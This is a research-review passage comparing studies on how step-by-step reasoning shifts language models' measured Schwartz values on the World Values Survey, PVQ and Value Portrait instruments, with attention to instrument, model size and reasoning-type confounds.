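Zhang and colleagues prompted models to reason and reached a different conclusion. They added "Let's think step by step" to their questions from the World Values Survey and compared the value scores with those from direct answers. On average across models, hedonism rose most (+0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1), followed by achievement (+0.047). Power fell slightly (−0.014), and benevolence and universalism hardly changed.

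The researchers interpret this as a shift towards self-enhancement and conservation. The shift towards self-enhancement is doubtful, because power, the central value in that group, fell. Hedonism, which rose most, belongs only partly to the group. Still, the results count against the idea that reasoning of any kind makes a model more caring, at least if the scores measure what their names suggest.

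An average close to zero can also hide large changes in individual models, if some scores rise and others fall by similar amounts. In the same paper's experiment on steering values, step-by-step reasoning changed the benevolence score by 0.72 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and by 0.22 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The published figures give the size of each change but not its direction.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the direction of the shift depends on tuning. They say reasoning moves instruction-tuned models towards human respondents, with small angles such as 9.2° for GPT-3.5 Turbo, while base models move less predictably, with larger angles such as 17.3° for Qwen3-8B-Base. The appendix shows that the 17.3° is the change in the angle of a line drawn from the centre of the model's answers to the centre of people's answers on a two-dimensional map. The angle was 18.7° without reasoning and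 1.4° with it. For the tuned version of Qwen3-8B, the angle changed by nearly as much, 15.6°.

The appendix lists 50 Qwen and Llama models. The median change in angle was about 5° for the 26 base models and 8° for the 24 tuned ones, the reverse of what the text suggests. The distances are more informative than the angles, and they weakly support the researchers' account. With reasoning, 19 of the 24 tuned models moved closer to people, compared with 16 of the 26 base models, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The distance between Qwen3-8B and people fell from 5.62 to 4.04 for the base version and from 1.80 to 0.80 for the tuned one. The map distorts long distances, so these figures are only rough.

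Reasoning also reduced models' overall sensitivity to the background situations in the prompts, from 1.58 to 1.39 (a 12% drop, though the paper reports 8%). Sensitivity to economic pressure, social norms and hierarchy each fell by 10% to 14%, while sensitivity to community risk rose by 13%. A model's answers may therefore vary less across most situations when it reasons. This fits only loosely with Liu and colleagues' finding that reasoning made models reproduce the mixture of opinions in their training data more faithfully.

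### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in scale can't explain why benevolence rises in one study and hedonism in the other. A change of 0.056 on a 0-to-1 scale equals 0.28 points on the 1-to-6 scale, about the same as Claude's 0.30 rise in benevolence. Centring doesn't explain it either. *Value Portrait* centres its scores and Zhang and colleagues do not, but centring theirs would probably turn their flat result for benevolence into a fall, even further from *Value Portrait*'s rise.

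The choice of instrument explains at least part of the disagreement about how reasoning changes a model's values, because the two instruments give conflicting profiles even for a model that does no reasoning. On *Value Portrait*'s replies, GPT-4o-mini scored highest on benevolence (+0.46) and below its average on hedonism (−0.06), but on the survey questions hedonism was among its top values.

The steering experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives further evidence that the effect of reasoning depends on the questions. Step-by-step reasoning moved the ten values by an average of 0.51 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.24 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, which is about safety, it moved them by only 0.05 and 0.08.

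The models also differ. The large rises in benevolence came from big commercial or frontier models, while the 50 Qwen and Llama models have at most 14 billion parameters. *Value Portrait*'s own results for distilled models of that size are mixed. DeepSeek-V3 appears in both studies and could have allowed a direct comparison, but Zhang and colleagues show only its movement on the map, not how its scores on the ten values changed.

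The kind of reasoning could matter too. A short prompt makes GPT-3.5 Turbo write a few sentences of explanation, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained to reason at length and can reconsider its first impression. A prompted base model may not reason at all, since it might continue "Let's think step by step" with any text that could follow those words on a web page. The published results can't separate this factor from the others because the two studies never applied both kinds of reasoning to the same model and questions. Running Claude on the survey questions with its thinking mode on and off would be a simple start. If benevolence stayed flat in that test too, the instrument would be the more likely cause.

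### Reasoning models on the PVQ

The results above come from replies linked to PVQ scores or from a different survey. There is less evidence about how reasoning models answer the PVQ itself. Song and colleagues gave the 40-item version to OpenAI's two open-weight reasoning models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, and measured how clearly their ratings separated the ten values. The larger model had an eta-squared of .510, close to the average of .526 for all eight models in the experiment. The smaller model had .200, below the .231 expected by chance.

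The two GPT-OSS models also differed in how closely their rankings on the 21-item PVQ matched those on the other version of the questionnaire. The rank correlation was .81 for GPT-OSS-120B and .42 for GPT-OSS-20B. Reasoning training evidently doesn't guarantee a clear value profile, although the smaller model's problem may partly be trouble giving answers at all. In the test of whether models recognise what an item measures, GPT-OSS-20B returned so many empty responses that the researchers excluded it.

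On that test, GPT-OSS-120B's F1 score for the PVQ-40 (.79) matched the best of the other models, and its score for the 44-item Big Five questionnaire (.98) was the highest of all. Yet its own Big Five ratings barely separated the five traits, with an eta-squared of .146 against .093 expected by chance. A reasoning model can therefore accurately identify what an item measures without giving answers that produce a sharp profile. This is evidence against the theory that such profiles come mainly from models recognising the test.

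The experiment doesn't include a version of either GPT-OSS model without reasoning training, so we can't tell from the scores whether that training made the differences between values larger or smaller. Both models have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort, and giving them the PVQ at each setting would at least show whether longer reasoning changes the ratings.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, a different team (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave the 40-item PVQ to ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The prompt told each model to compare the person in the portrait with its own "operating principles and alignment directives" and forbade it to answer that an AI has no feelings. It asked for the score first and then one or two sentences of reasoning, so the written explanation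 could not influence the rating, though any hidden thinking before the answer still could.

The same models then responded to dilemmas that set two values against each other, such as power against universalism in a dispute over a dam. The models had to say what the people involved should do and why, and GPT-4o rated how strongly each answer expressed the two values. The relative score for benevolence was higher than on the PVQ in all ten models, by an average of 0.64 points. The score for universalism was lower in eight of them, by an average of 0.53, and the score for power was lower in nine, by an average of 0.38.

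These changes don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the task changed along with the amount of explanation. Judging a dispute over a dam is different from comparing oneself with a stranger, and GPT-4o supplied the ratings instead of the models themselves. Still, benevolence and universalism moved in opposite directions when the models had to argue for a decision, so it is risky to assume that reasoning would strengthen both as a single "ethical" tendency. *Value Portrait*'s smallest distilled model showed the same split, with benevolence 0.24 higher than in the Qwen chat model and universalism 0.51 lower.

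None of these studies isolates the effect of reasoning training on PVQ scores. Doing so would require testing checkpoints saved just before and just after reinforcement learning, each with and without reasoning text. The training tasks would also need to be limited to subjects such as mathematics and programming, because developers often add rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness at the same stage. Those rewards are a form of preference training and could themselves raise benevolence scores.
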